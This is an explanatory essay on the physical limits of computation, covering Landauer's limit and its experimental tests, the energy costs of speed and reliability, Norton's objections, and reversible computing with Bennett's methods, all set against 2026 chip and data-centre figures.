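# Physical limits of computation and what they imply for superintelligence

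## What is being limited, and where computing stands in 2026

Computing is a physical process. A computer uses energy, gives off heat, takes up space and needs time to send signals, and the laws of physics limit how much computing a given amount of energy, mass, space or time can yield. These limits hold whether or not anyone could build a machine that reaches them.

Physical limits on computing may constrain a superintelligence, meaning an AI system that far surpasses humans in practically all intellectual work. Suppose such a system had to guard humanity by spotting dangers early, working out how they would unfold and choosing what to do about them. Whether it could do enough computing for this job depends on how much physics allows and how much the job needs. We can determine the amount physics allows fairly well once we specify the kind of machine and how much energy it has, but the amount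 the job needs is much harder to estimate.

### The units

A bit is the smallest unit of information and has two possible states, conventionally 0 and 1. A logical operation takes bits as input and produces bits as output. AND, for example, takes two bits and outputs 1 only if both are 1. An operation is logically irreversible if its output doesn't always determine its input. AND is irreversible because three different pairs of inputs produce 0. The simplest irreversible operation is bit erasure, which resets a bit to a fixed value so that its earlier value is gone from the computer.

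A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers with a fractional part. Multiplying two long numbers takes a circuit hundreds or thousands of logical operations, depending on the precision, which is the number of bits each number takes up. Scientific simulations commonly use 64 bits and AI systems 16 or fewer, so a figure in FLOP means little without the precision.

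Energy is measured in joules and power in watts, and one watt is one joule per second. A 2,000-watt kettle that runs for two minutes uses 240,000 joules. Similarly, FLOP measures an amount of computing and FLOP/s measures the rate of computing. A machine's speed in FLOP/s equals its energy efficiency, in FLOP per joule, multiplied by its power in watts.

Entropy measures how many states a system could be in. One coin under a cloth can lie in two ways, and ten coins can lie in 1,024. Entropy is the logarithm of this count, so ten coins have ten times the entropy of one, not 512 times. Total entropy never decreases. Erasing a bit reduces its possible states from two to one, so entropy must increase somewhere else, normally through heat released into the surroundings. The physicist Jess Riedel, in Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel, Spring 2020* (2020), describes temperature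 as the exchange rate between energy and entropy. The minimum heat released by erasing one bit is called the Landauer limit, which *The World Model Planning Accelerator (WMPA)* (2026) gives as about 2.87 × 10⁻²¹ joules at 300 kelvin, roughly room temperature.

Numbers of that size are easiest to compare in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. For example, 10¹⁵ is three orders of magnitude larger than 10¹². Few estimates of this kind are accurate to better than one order of magnitude, and a factor of two seldom changes a conclusion.

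### Four things that physics limits

People can feel the limit on operations per joule when a phone grows warm in the hand. The battery stores a fixed amount of energy, and each calculation turns a little of it into heat. The International Energy Agency (IEA) compares the heat that an AI data centre must remove from a single server rack, a cabinet about the size of a large refrigerator, to the output of 30 gas boilers.

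Physics also limits how many operations a kilogram of matter can perform per second, and exceeding that rate requires more matter. This ceiling, called Bremermann's limit, is enormously high.

The number of bits that fit in a region is also finite. Smaller print fits more words on a bookshelf, but only until the letters are as small as the specks of ink that form them. The ultimate limit is the Bekenstein bound, which depends on the region's radius and energy.

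Then there is the speed of signals. Anyone who has talked over a satellite link knows the pause before the other person answers, and no equipment can remove it, because nothing travels faster than light. The delay matters even inside one machine. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, work out that light covers only 16 centimetres during one clock tick of an H100, a widely used AI chip from Nvidia. (CMOS is the transistor technology in nearly all of today's chips.)

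### How to make an estimate

The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose the resource that is scarce, such as a battery, a power station, a kilogram of matter or the sunlight that reaches the Earth.
2. Calculate the ceiling for that resource.
3. Discount it for cooling and for errors. A computer has to get rid of its waste heat, and a bit that random jostling can flip is no use.
4. Estimate how much computing the task needs.
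5. Compare the two.

*GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, puts the limit set by the Earth's energy at roughly 2 × 10³⁸ FLOP a year. It multiplies about 5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per joule, Ho and colleagues' estimate of the best efficiency CMOS chips could ever reach, by about 5 × 10²² joules, which is 1% of the energy the Earth gives off in a year. Both inputs already allow for practical constraints. The energy is capped at 1% because more waste heat could do massive environmental damage, and the efficiency estimate allows each transistor ten to a hundred times the theoretical minimum energy so that it holds its state reliably.

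The largest training run that *GATE* lists is Google DeepMind's Gemini Ultra, at about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. (Training is the computing that produces an AI model.) The annual ceiling is about four trillion times that. This overstates the margin, though, because the efficiency figure is for 4-bit operations. If the energy of an operation grows with the square of its precision, as Ho and colleagues expect, the same energy allows only a sixteenth as many 16-bit FLOP. The assumptions about energy and efficiency matter far more than the precision. With other choices for them, *GATE* gets anything from 8 × 10³⁴ to 5 × 10⁴¹ FLOP a year, a range of nearly seven orders of magnitude.

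### What a ceiling can and cannot show

If a task needs more computing than the ceiling allows, nobody can do it by that method. But a task that needs far less than the ceiling may still go undone if nobody builds the machine, writes the software or collects the data. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) reasonably describes ceilings near the Landauer limit as "conceptual yardsticks far beyond current hardware".

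Some physical limits on computation are so high that they rule out almost nothing. In a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, Joseph Carlsmith asks how much computing it would take to match the human brain. He mentions the physicist Seth Lloyd's calculation that a one-kilogram, one-litre computer could perform at most 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second, but sets it aside as unhelpful because such a computer's memory would resemble a thermonuclear explosion.

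Lower ceilings tend to be more useful but less firm. The CMOS figure in the *GATE* example is only a few hundred times better than chips of 2023, so it is relevant to the coming decades. But it assumes digital chips that throw away the energy of every switch, and Ho and colleagues leave out designs that recover that energy. A different kind of computer could exceed their ceiling without breaking any law of physics. To assess a claim that physics forbids some amount of computing, a reader needs to know which law forbids it and for which machines.

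### From bit erasures to FLOP

The Landauer limit applies to erased bits, while nearly everyone who writes about AI counts FLOP. Converting between the two requires knowing how many bits a FLOP erases, which depends on the circuit.

*Irreversible Bit Erasures in Binary Multipliers* (Hänninen, Takala and Lent, 2011) counts the bits lost at each logic gate in several multiplier designs. The designs are for quantum-dot cellular automata, an experimental alternative to the transistor, but they use long multiplication, as people do on paper. Multiplying two n-digit binary numbers this way means forming n² small products and adding them up. Each small product requires an AND gate, which erases up to two bits, and an adder with three gates, which erases up to six, so the total is at most 8n² bits.

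Other ways of counting give very different totals for 64-bit numbers:

| What the count covers | Bits erased per operation |
| --- | --- |
| Least possible loss, treating an integer multiplication as one indivisible step (n + 1) | 65 |
| The two input numbers and nothing else | 128 |
| Best multiplier design, 53-bit numbers | 2.2 × 10⁴ |
| Best multiplier design, 64-bit numbers | 3.3 × 10⁴ |
| Most wasteful design that Hänninen and colleagues compare, 64-bit numbers | 1.1 × 10⁵ |
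| One erasure per transistor switch, scaled up from Ho and colleagues' 4-bit range | 8 × 10³ to 8 × 10⁵ |

The 53-bit row applies to a 64-bit FLOP because the format uses the other bits for the sign and exponent, which a circuit doesn't have to multiply. Most heavy computing pairs each multiplication with an addition, which erases far fewer bits, and chip makers count the pair as two FLOP. Halving 2.2 × 10⁴ therefore gives a reasonable average of about 10⁴ bit erasures per 64-bit FLOP. By the same square rule, a 16-bit FLOP erases about 600 bits.

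The figure is uncertain by a factor of ten or more either way. Real chips switch many transistors that do no arithmetic, which raises the figure. Hänninen and colleagues think designers could cut the losses a great deal, and the gap between 65 and 22,000 suggests there is room to do so.

The number of bit erasures assumed per FLOP can reverse a conclusion. *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) assumes 128 and estimates that the brain performs up to 6.24 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. Those figures imply a minimum power of 2.37 watts, well below the 15 to 20 watts the brain uses. Assuming 10⁴ erasures instead raises the minimum to about 185 watts, far more than the brain uses. That would mean either that the brain performs far fewer FLOP/s or that it doesn't work by erasing bits the way a digital multiplier does. More generally, Carlsmith argues that the conversion between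 FLOP and bit erasures holds for machines that perform standard FLOP, but needs a separate argument for anything else.

### The baseline in 2026

The best-documented reference for efficiency is the H100, which Nvidia launched in 2022. Ho and colleagues put its performance at about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for 700 watts, or 1.4 × 10¹² FLOP per joule, at 16-bit precision. Newer chips are more efficient. The same paper cites a doubling time of about 2.7 years for the efficiency of graphics processors, the family that includes AI chips like the H100. If that rate has held, a 2026 chip is about three times as efficient as the H100.

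A whole site performs fewer FLOP per joule than its AI chips alone, because the processors, memory and network equipment around them also draw power. Epoch AI (2026), a research institute that tracks AI hardware, projects that Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee, will hold the equivalent of 1.824 million H100s and use 1,531 megawatts when complete. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* defines an H100-equivalent as the peak performance of one H100. That is 840 watts per H100-equivalent, or about 1.2 × 10¹² FLOP per joule if the equivalence holds at 16 bits. For both the chip and the site, 10¹² FLOP per joule is a good enough approximation.

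These are all peak rates. Useful output is lower, sometimes much lower, because a chip may have to wait for data from memory. *The World Model Planning Accelerator (WMPA)* explains that such a chip gains nothing from faster arithmetic.

The largest AI site by power in November 2026 was Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle, at about 1,037 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). Colossus 2 was second at about 946 megawatts, though Epoch AI's *AI data centers* ranked it first by computing capacity. Either site can draw somewhat more power than the city of San Diego uses on average (about 800 megawatts). Epoch's figures measure capacity rather than actual draw and exclude cooling, and about 80% of such estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. To the nearest order of magnitude, the largest AI site of 2026 has a power capacity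 of 10⁹ watts and a peak of about 10²¹ FLOP/s at 16 bits.

The world's data centres used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to the IEA, an average of about 5.5 × 10¹⁰ watts. This total includes email, video and other non-AI work, so it overstates AI's consumption. But AI's share is rising, since consumption at AI-focused sites grew by 50% in 2025, against 17% for data centres as a whole. The IEA projects that data centres will use 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, or about 3% of the world's electricity.

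These figures go out of date at very different rates. By Epoch AI's count, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, a pace that multiplies it by ten in about two years. Energy efficiency doubles every 2.7 years, so a tenfold gain would take about nine years. Most of the growth in the record therefore comes from more chips and more power, and much less from better efficiency.

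## The minimum energy of erasing a bit

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that a computer must give off heat whenever it discards information, however well engineers build it. The minimum heat, called the Landauer limit, is kT ln 2 per erased bit, where k is Boltzmann's constant (about 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin), T is the absolute temperature, and ln 2 is about 0.693. Dividing a supply of energy by this minimum gives the largest number of bits that the energy can erase.

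### One particle in a box

A sealed box with a single gas particle inside and a thin partition across the middle can store one bit. The bit is 0 if the particle is on the left and 1 if it is on the right. The walls are at room temperature and keep the particle at that temperature. Erasing the bit requires moving the particle to the left side without knowing where it starts.

One way is to pull out the partition, so that the particle can wander through the whole box, and then push a piston slowly in from the right until it reaches the middle. Sliding the partition back in leaves the particle on the left. Moving the partition takes no energy in principle, but pushing the piston does, because the particle keeps hitting it. A one-particle gas in a volume V exerts an average pressure of kT/V. Adding up pressure times change in volume while the volume halves gives the work:

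W = ∫ (kT/V) dV, from V/2 to V, = kT ln 2

The particle has the same average energy at the end as at the start, so all of this work passes through the walls into the room as heat. This heat is 2.87 × 10⁻²¹ joules at 300 kelvin and 2.87 × 10⁻²³ joules at 3 kelvin.

Whatever the mechanism, erasure takes a bit from two possible states to one. Entropy is k times the natural logarithm of the number of equally likely states, so the bit loses k ln 2 of entropy and the surroundings must gain at least that much. Surroundings at temperature T gain entropy Q/T when they absorb heat Q. Therefore Q must be at least kT ln 2, whether the bit is a particle in a box, a magnet or the charge on a transistor.

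The argument assumes that the bit is random. Someone who knows that the particle is on the right can slide its whole compartment to the left without squeezing it, which takes no energy in principle. Energy is needed when one fixed procedure has to work for both starting positions. A logic gate that discards its inputs can lose only part of the information in them. An AND gate with two random inputs starts with two bits of entropy, and its output has only 0.81 bits, so the gate must release at least 1.19 times the Landauer limit as heat.

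An older thought experiment by the physicist Leo Szilard leads to the same minimum. Anyone who learns which side the particle is on can put a piston on the empty side, let the particle push it back and collect kT ln 2 of work from the room's heat. As *Feedback traps for virtual potentials* (2016) explains, the second law of thermodynamics still holds because erasing the record of the particle's position takes at least as much work. If erasure took less, an engine could run forever on the room's heat.

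### Von Neumann's estimate

The mathematician John von Neumann suggested in a 1949 lecture that a computer must dissipate about kT ln 2 for every elementary act of information, including each two-way decision and each transmission of a bit. The quantity was correct, but he applied it to too many operations.

A NOT operation, which swaps 0 and 1, amounts to turning the box around. There are two possible states before the operation and two after it, so the bit's entropy doesn't fall and the entropy of the surroundings doesn't have to rise. Copying a random bit into a blank cell also keeps the number of possible states at two, since the pair starts as 00 or 10 and ends as 00 or 11. But copying over a cell that already holds unknown data erases that data.

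*Demonstration of Superconductor Shift Registers with Energy Dissipation Below Landauer's Thermodynamic Limit* (Tolpygo, 2025) reports circuits that move bits while dissipating less energy than von Neumann's minimum. These shift registers pass bits along a row of cells without erasing them. The difference between moving and erasing bits matters little for an ordinary chip, which erases bits all the time, but reversible computing depends on it.

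### Why a refrigerator does not help

The limit is proportional to temperature, so the minimum heat released by erasing a bit at 3 kelvin is a hundredth of that at 300 kelvin. But cooling a computer on Earth doesn't save that much energy, because a refrigerator has to do work to move the heat to surroundings at about 300 kelvin.

An ideal refrigerator that removes heat Q at a cold temperature T₁ and releases it at a warmer temperature T₂ needs work of Q × (T₂/T₁ − 1). The heat released at the warm end is this work plus Q, which equals Q × T₂/T₁. If Q = kT₁ ln 2, the cold temperature cancels and the heat released is kT₂ ln 2.

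| Temperature of the bit | Heat from erasing it (J) | Work by an ideal refrigerator (J) | Heat released at 300 K (J) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 300 K | 2.87 × 10⁻²¹ | 0 | 2.87 × 10⁻²¹ |
| 77 K | 7.4 × 10⁻²² | 2.13 × 10⁻²¹ | 2.87 × 10⁻²¹ |
| 4.2 K | 4.0 × 10⁻²³ | 2.83 × 10⁻²¹ | 2.87 × 10⁻²¹ |
| 3 K | 2.9 × 10⁻²³ | 2.84 × 10⁻²¹ | 2.87 × 10⁻²¹ |

Erasing a bit creates k ln 2 of entropy, which the refrigerator only passes along. The temperature at which the heat finally leaves sets the minimum energy. Real refrigerators use more work than an ideal one, so refrigeration by itself raises the minimum. It can still save energy in practice if it allows a different kind of device that wastes far less. A computer in a cold place, such as deep space, can have a lower minimum because its heat can leave at a low temperature without a refrigerator.

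### Tests with beads, magnets and an ion

The heat involved is so small that experimenters took half a century to test the principle directly. Antoine Bérut and colleagues were the first to do so, in 2012, using a silica bead about 2 micrometres across in an optical trap, which holds small objects with a focused laser beam. The bead contained hundreds of billions of atoms, but only its position represented the bit. It could sit in either of two neighbouring wells, one standing for 0 and the other for 1.

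To erase the bit, they lowered the laser's intensity, which lowered the barrier between the wells. They then nudged the bead towards the chosen well and raised the barrier again. According to *A friendly guide to exorcising Maxwell's demon* (2025), a piezoelectric motor provided the nudge by shifting the bead's chamber relative to the laser, which in effect tilted the wells. Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto (2015), in *Information and thermodynamics*, report that the average heat released fell as the erasure cycles grew longer, and levelled off at the Landauer limit. Single runs can release more or less heat than the average because the water kicks the bead at random.

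The erasure in this test was only partial, because the bead sometimes ended in the wrong well. This complicates the comparison, since an unreliable reset leaves some of the bit's entropy in place and so has a lower minimum energy. The same entropy argument gives a minimum of 53% of kT ln 2 for a reset that fails one time in ten.

*High-precision test of Landauer's principle in a feedback trap* (Yonggun Jun, Momčilo Gavrilov and John Bechhoefer, 2014) describes a cleaner test. A feedback trap repeatedly measures a particle's position and applies the force that a pair of wells would exert on it there. The wells exist only in the control software. Since the experimenters choose the force, they can calculate the work done on the particle instead of detecting about 10⁻²¹ joules of heat. The work for slow erasure matched Landauer's value. In a control experiment, similar manipulations that left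 the number of possible states unchanged needed almost no work, which is good evidence that the work goes into erasing the bit and not into moving the particle.

Hong (2014), in *Experimental verification of Landauer's principle in erasure of nanomagnetic memory bits*, points out that a bead in water is very different from a computer memory. A nanomagnet is more similar. It stores a bit in the direction of its magnetisation, and erasing the bit takes two magnetic fields at right angles, one to remove the barrier between the directions and one to select the final direction. In the published version, *Experimental test of Landauer's principle in single-bit operations on nanomagnetic memory bits*, Hong, Lambson and colleagues (2016) measured the energy needed to erase a bit as about 4.2 × 10⁻²¹ joules at 300 kelvin. This is nearly 50% above the Landauer limit, and they describe the result as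 consistent with the limit.

The principle also holds at much lower temperatures. *Nonequilibrium thermodynamics of erasure with superconducting flux logic* (2020) reports 100,000 erasures for each procedure in a superconducting circuit at 0.5 kelvin, where the limit is 4.8 × 10⁻²⁴ joules. The distribution of work over those runs agreed with theory. Physics World describes a quantum test in which Feng and colleagues partially erased information held in the internal state of a single trapped ion. They monitored that state and the ion's vibrations, and confirmed that the principle applies there too.

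All these experiments count only the energy that the bit exchanges with its surroundings. The lasers, magnets and refrigerators use far more. The results are strong evidence for the minimum, but they don't show that a whole computer could get near it.

### The niobium vortex of 2026

In *Approaching Landauer's limit in a single superconducting vortex memory bit* (*Nature Communications*, 24 September 2026), Fridman, Keren and colleagues report a memory bit that runs at about five times the Landauer limit. The bit is a vortex, a tiny whirlpool of electric current that carries a fixed amount of magnetic field through a superconductor. They pushed a single vortex back and forth between two resting places in a niobium film 55 nanometres thick, at 4.2 kelvin.

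The researchers tracked the vortex's magnetic field with a sensor on a fine tip and calculated the work from how far the vortex's motion lagged behind the force. The heat was too faint to measure directly. Five times the limit at 4.2 kelvin is about 2 × 10⁻²² joules. At 150,000 cycles a second, their highest frequency, that makes 3 × 10⁻¹⁷ watts, less than a thousandth of what the best thermometer of the kind they use can detect.

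In one configuration the work was as low as four times the limit per cycle. The vortex crosses the barrier twice in each cycle, there and back. An erasure requires one crossing if the vortex starts on the wrong side, which happens half the time, and none otherwise. When random hops are rare, a cycle therefore takes four times as much work as an erasure. Fridman and colleagues simulated the erasure with parameters fitted to their measurements, and the simulated work was about five times the limit at 150 kilohertz.

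When the driving was slow, the measured work even fell below the limit. The vortex had time to hop at random between its two places during each cycle, so any bit stored there would have been lost. In the first part of the cycle, the force confines the vortex to one side, and its entropy passes to the surroundings. As the force relaxes, the vortex's position becomes random again and the entropy returns. By the end of the cycle, the surroundings have gained almost no entropy, and the bit is no longer erased.

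Yonathan Anahory, who led the study with Nofar Fridman, told JNS in *Israeli research could pave way for more energy-efficient computing* that the bit "can run at approximately five times Landauer's limit". This claim goes beyond the experiment, because nobody has measured the erasure. Amir (2026), in *'Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics'*, notes that refrigeration considerably reduces the claimed million-fold advantage over today's chips. Even an ideal refrigerator would multiply the energy by 71, to about 1.4 × 10⁻²⁰ joules per erasure, which is five times the limit at room temperature. The result is better evidence of how little energy a very small bit can waste than of how much a working memory would use.

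### Apparent exceptions

Some experiments have erased bits using less than kT ln 2 of energy. *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (2025) describes one with a silica bead in a feedback trap whose two wells have different sizes. Suppose the compartment for 0 in the box has twice the volume of the compartment for 1. Resetting a random bit to 0 then takes on average only half of kT ln 2, because the particle ends up with more room. But writing a 1 later means squeezing the particle into the smaller compartment, which takes kT ln 2. If half the written bits are 1s, writing takes an average of half of kT ln 2 per bit, which exactly cancels the energy saved during erasure, so a computer that reuses its memory gains nothing overall.

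NiPS Laboratory (2016), a group at the University of Perugia, challenges Landauer more directly. It operated an OR gate, which is logically irreversible, with very little energy and concluded that no minimum exists. Whether this contradicts Landauer depends on what happened to the inputs. If they remain in the apparatus after the gate has produced its output, no information has been lost yet, and Landauer's minimum applies when someone resets them. Operating a logically irreversible gate does not necessarily erase information, so an energy estimate should count the bits that the whole machine discards.

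The step from entropy to energy also assumes that the surroundings absorb the entropy as heat. Joan Vaccaro and Stephen Barnett showed in 2011 that they could in principle absorb it through another conserved quantity, such as angular momentum. The computer would then need a supply of particles with aligned spins, which would become disordered as it ran. Realigning them would require getting rid of the entropy some other way, so this doesn't help a machine whose only large resource is energy.

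### The cost of speed

Erasing a bit at exactly the Landauer limit would take infinitely long. Proesmans, Ehrich and Bechhoefer (2020), in *Finite-time Landauer principle*, showed that erasing a bit in a time τ takes extra work proportional to 1/τ.

Experiments with beads have to run slowly to get close to the limit because of friction. The drag on a bead moving through water is proportional to its speed, so the work needed to move it a distance d against the drag in time τ is proportional to d²/τ. For a 2-micrometre bead that travels one micrometre through water at room temperature, friction adds roughly 4 kT divided by the time in seconds. Erasing the bit in 40 seconds would then take about 15% more energy than the limit, and erasing it in one second would take between six and seven times the limit.

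Smaller bits can be much faster because they move a shorter distance against less friction. The abstract *Reaching the Landauer limit at high speeds with a quantum nanomagnet* describes the aim as minimizing the product of work and relaxation time. In 2018 Rocco Gaudenzi and colleagues reported fast erasure with the minimum possible energy in magnetic molecules at 1 kelvin. Fridman and colleagues estimate that a vortex could switch 250 million times a second at about ten times the Landauer limit.

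Even a perfect device would need extra energy to erase a bit quickly. *Finite-Time Processes In Quantum Thermodynamics* (2024) derives a correction to Landauer's bound for a single electron-like particle and attributes it to the minimum time the particle needs to reach equilibrium with its surroundings. Dimensional analysis suggests that this time is about ħ/kT, where ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π. At 300 kelvin, that is 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁴ seconds. One clock tick of an H100 is about 20,000 times longer, so the correction should be negligible in today's chips. Friction and electrical resistance matter much more in actual devices.

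### The cost of reliability

A stored bit needs an energy barrier between its two states, or thermal motion will flip it. The chance that thermal motion carries the bit over a barrier of height E on any one attempt is about e^(−E/kT), so the bit's expected lifetime grows exponentially with the height of the barrier.

In the niobium film, one pair of resting places has a barrier of about 21 kT, and the vortex hops between them about 7,000 times a second, which makes the pair useless for storage. Another pair has a barrier of about 43 kT, and in the simulation the vortex hops roughly once in 12 days. With a barrier of about 130 kT, the bit would last many times the present age of the universe. But driving the vortex back and forth at that barrier height took about 3 × 10⁻²⁰ joules a cycle, at least 15 times as much as for the pairs where the vortex hops most often.

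The same exponential gives a rough estimate of the switching energy a large computer needs. The largest AI site of 2026 peaks at about 10²¹ FLOP/s at 16 bits, or 6 × 10²³ erasures a second at about 600 erasures per FLOP. If each erasure uses a switching energy E and fails with probability e^(−E/kT), limiting the whole site to one error a second requires an E of about 55 kT, or 79 times the Landauer limit. Limiting it to one error a year requires about 104 times the limit. The energy rises by only about a third even though the error rate falls by a factor of more than ten million, so the estimate depends little on how many errors the site can tolerate. Both figures are near the top of the range that Ho and colleagues allow for each transistor, which is ten to a hundred times the limit.

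None of this raises the Landauer limit. A circuit could in principle recover most of its switching energy instead of turning it into heat, and reversible computing relies on doing so. Storing a bit can also take very little energy. *Cost of remembering a bit of information* (2017) presents a model and an experiment in which a memory refreshes its contents periodically, and concludes that frequent enough refreshing can make the energy arbitrarily small for a given storage time and error rate. For an estimate, kT ln 2 is the minimum energy per bit erased, while about 100 kT ln 2 is more realistic for a machine that dissipates all its switching energy.

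### Norton's objections

The most persistent critic of Landauer's principle is John Norton, a philosopher of physics at the University of Pittsburgh. He argues that the usual proofs fail, but he doesn't claim to have a machine that erases bits with less energy than the principle requires.

One of his arguments, published with John Earman in 1998, challenges the common use of Landauer's principle to defend the second law against devices like Szilard's engine. If a proof of the principle assumes the second law, the principle can't also be used to defend that law, and if the proof doesn't assume it, the proof needs some other foundation, which nobody has supplied. Charles Bennett, a physicist at IBM who did much to develop the theory, replied in 2003 that the principle is in a sense a restatement of the second law but still helps to explain why such devices fail. The circularity doesn't weaken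 the limit on how much computing a joule of energy allows, because that limit follows from the second law, which is among the best-tested laws in physics.

Norton also disputes the entropy that the proofs assign to a random bit. A particle behind a partition is confined to one side. Not knowing which side doesn't give the particle more room, so on his view its thermodynamic entropy is the same before erasure as after. In the box, removing the partition creates entropy because the particle spreads into the empty half. Norton says nobody has shown that every method of erasure needs such a step.

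In 2007 James Ladyman and colleagues offered a proof that doesn't rely on assigning entropy to random data. They connected a memory to a one-particle gas and showed that if erasing the memory took less energy than kT ln 2, the combined device could turn heat into work on average, with no other effect. Norton answered in 2011 that the idealised steps allowed in their proof could be combined into a device that breaks the second law anyway, so the proof's assumptions are inconsistent. He also thinks the steps ignore thermal fluctuations. A piston light enough to respond to one particle would jitter too much for anyone to move it gently.

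Andrew Jordan and Sreenath Manikandan defend Landauer's principle against Norton in *Some Like It Hot*, a published exchange of letters. They use the example of a memory with N equally likely states instead of two, for which the minimum becomes kT ln N. The experiments also count against the broadest form of Norton's doubts, whatever is wrong with the proofs. The work that Jun and colleagues measured approached kT ln 2 when they erased a bit and was close to zero when they didn't.

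Norton's point about fluctuations is harder to dismiss, but it implies that computing takes more energy than Landauer's minimum. By his calculation, for a molecular-scale step to be 20 times as likely to end in its final state as in its starting state, it must create at least k ln 20 of entropy, more than four times k ln 2. He applies this to every step, whether or not it erases anything. If he is right, kT ln 2 is still a valid lower bound on the energy needed to erase a bit, though no machine could reach it. The result would matter more for reversible computing, because it would undercut the hope that such computing can go far below that bound.

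## When the energy minimum can be avoided

The Landauer limit applies when a computer loses information, but computing doesn't require losing any. A computer that loses none could in principle recover and reuse the energy it puts into each operation. Lloyd's *Ultimate physical limits to computation* compares this to borrowing energy from a battery, investing it in a logic gate and returning it afterwards. Reversible computing is the attempt to design computers that work this way. If it works, many supposed limits on operations per joule apply only to computers that lose information.

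### The Toffoli gate

An AND gate has two inputs and one output, so it loses information. The Toffoli gate has three inputs and three outputs. The first two bits, X and Y, pass through unchanged. The third bit, Z, flips only if X and Y are both 1.

| X, Y, Z before | X, Y, Z after |
| --- | --- |
| 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 1 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
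| 1, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 1 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 |

All eight outputs are different, so the output determines the input. Because the gate only swaps the last two rows, a second Toffoli gate undoes the first.

Fixing some of a Toffoli gate's inputs makes it act like a more familiar gate. If Z starts at 0, it ends as X AND Y. If X and Y are both 1, Z ends as the NOT of its starting value. If Y is 1 and Z starts at 0, Z ends as a copy of X. Any logical function can be built from AND, NOT and copying, so Toffoli gates alone can run any program.

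Leftover bits pile up, because each AND needs a fresh 0 for Z and leaves X and Y beside the answer. Erasing these bits in the ordinary way would release the heat that the gates had avoided, so Landauer thought that saving them only postponed the problem.

### Compute, copy, run backwards

In 1973 Bennett, in *Logical Reversibility of Computation*, showed how to clear the leftovers without erasing them. The method has three stages:

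1. Run the program, writing everything it would normally throw away into blank scratch memory.
2. Copy the answer into another piece of blank memory.
3. Run the first stage backwards, which returns the scratch memory to blank.

The machine ends with only the input and the answer. The program and the input determine every bit in the scratch memory, so the machine can use them to remove those bits.

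Bennett (2011), in *Notes on Landauer's Principle, Reversible Computation, and Maxwell's Demon*, gives a simple case. If two registers hold the same number, subtracting the first from the second sets the second to zero. Adding the first back restores the number, so no information is lost. A conventional computer wipes the second register without using the first and releases at least kT ln 2 per bit as heat, even though the first register already determines what those bits are.

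The machine usually has to keep the input, because otherwise two inputs with the same answer would end in the same state. If the machine can compute the input from the answer, as it can when it has encrypted a message and still has the key, a longer version of the method also clears the input.

The method takes about twice as many steps as the original program, which is tolerable. Memory is a bigger problem, since the scratch record grows with every step. At the earlier estimate of 600 erased bits per 16-bit FLOP, a chip running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would have to record 6 × 10¹⁷ bits a second, enough to fill an H100's 80 gigabytes of memory in about a microsecond.

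If a computer runs each 64-bit multiplication backwards as soon as it finishes, only the 64-bit result is left. The best ordinary multiplier loses about 22,000 bits per multiplication, so even if the program later erased the result in the usual way, it would lose over 300 times fewer bits.

### Saving memory with checkpoints

In 1989 Bennett found a way to use much less memory. The machine divides the program into segments and saves a checkpoint after each one, holding whatever it needs to continue from there. It uses the 1973 method within each segment, so the scratch memory is blank again before the next one starts. The checkpoints also need clearing, and the machine can clear one only by recomputing it from an earlier one. A program with four segments takes nine runs:

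| Run | What the machine does | Checkpoints held afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Computes checkpoint 1 from the input | 1 |
| 2 | Computes 2 from 1 | 1, 2 |
| 3 | Clears 1, using the input | 2 |
| 4 | Computes 3 from 2 | 2, 3 |
| 5 | Computes 4, the answer, from 3 | 2, 3, 4 |
| 6 | Clears 3, using 2 | 2, 4 |
| 7 | Computes 1 again from the input | 1, 2, 4 |
| 8 | Clears 2, using 1 | 1, 4 |
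| 9 | Clears 1, using the input | 4 |

The machine never holds more than two checkpoints besides the answer. Keeping all three until the end would take only seven runs, so here the scheme uses two extra runs to avoid holding a third checkpoint at the same time.

The trade improves for longer programs. *Relativized Separation of Reversible and Irreversible Space-Time Complexity Classes* (2017) gives the general rule: kⁿ segments take (2k − 1)ⁿ runs and at most n(k − 1) intermediate checkpoints. Here k is the number of pieces in each group and n is the number of levels of grouping, so the example above has k = 2 and n = 2. A program with 1,024 segments could use any of these:

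| k | n | Runs | Runs per segment | Most checkpoints held |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,024 | 1 | 2,047 | 2.0 | 1,023 |
| 32 | 2 | 3,969 | 3.9 | 62 |
| 4 | 5 | 16,807 | 16.4 | 15 |
| 2 | 10 | 59,049 | 57.7 | 10 |

Each run goes through its segment forwards and then backwards, which doubles the number of steps. With k = 32, the reversible program therefore takes about eight times as many steps as the original, and it saves energy only if each step uses less than an eighth of the energy of a step in the original.

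### What still takes energy

Errors are random, so running the computation backward cannot remove them. According to Lloyd, removing them takes a minimum power of ε kT ln 2, where ε is the number of erroneous bits per second, k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature of the surroundings. At 300 kelvin, removing a trillion errors a second would take only 3 × 10⁻⁹ watts.

That is optimistic if ε only counts errors, because the machine also has to locate each error. If one operation in a million fails at random, a perfectly compressed record of the failures takes about 21 bits per error, and the machine eventually has to erase that record. Erasing it would still release only about 1/50,000 of the Landauer limit per operation, averaged over all operations. But the circuits that look for errors make errors too, and Bennett says the thermodynamics of error correction "appears to be in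 its infancy".

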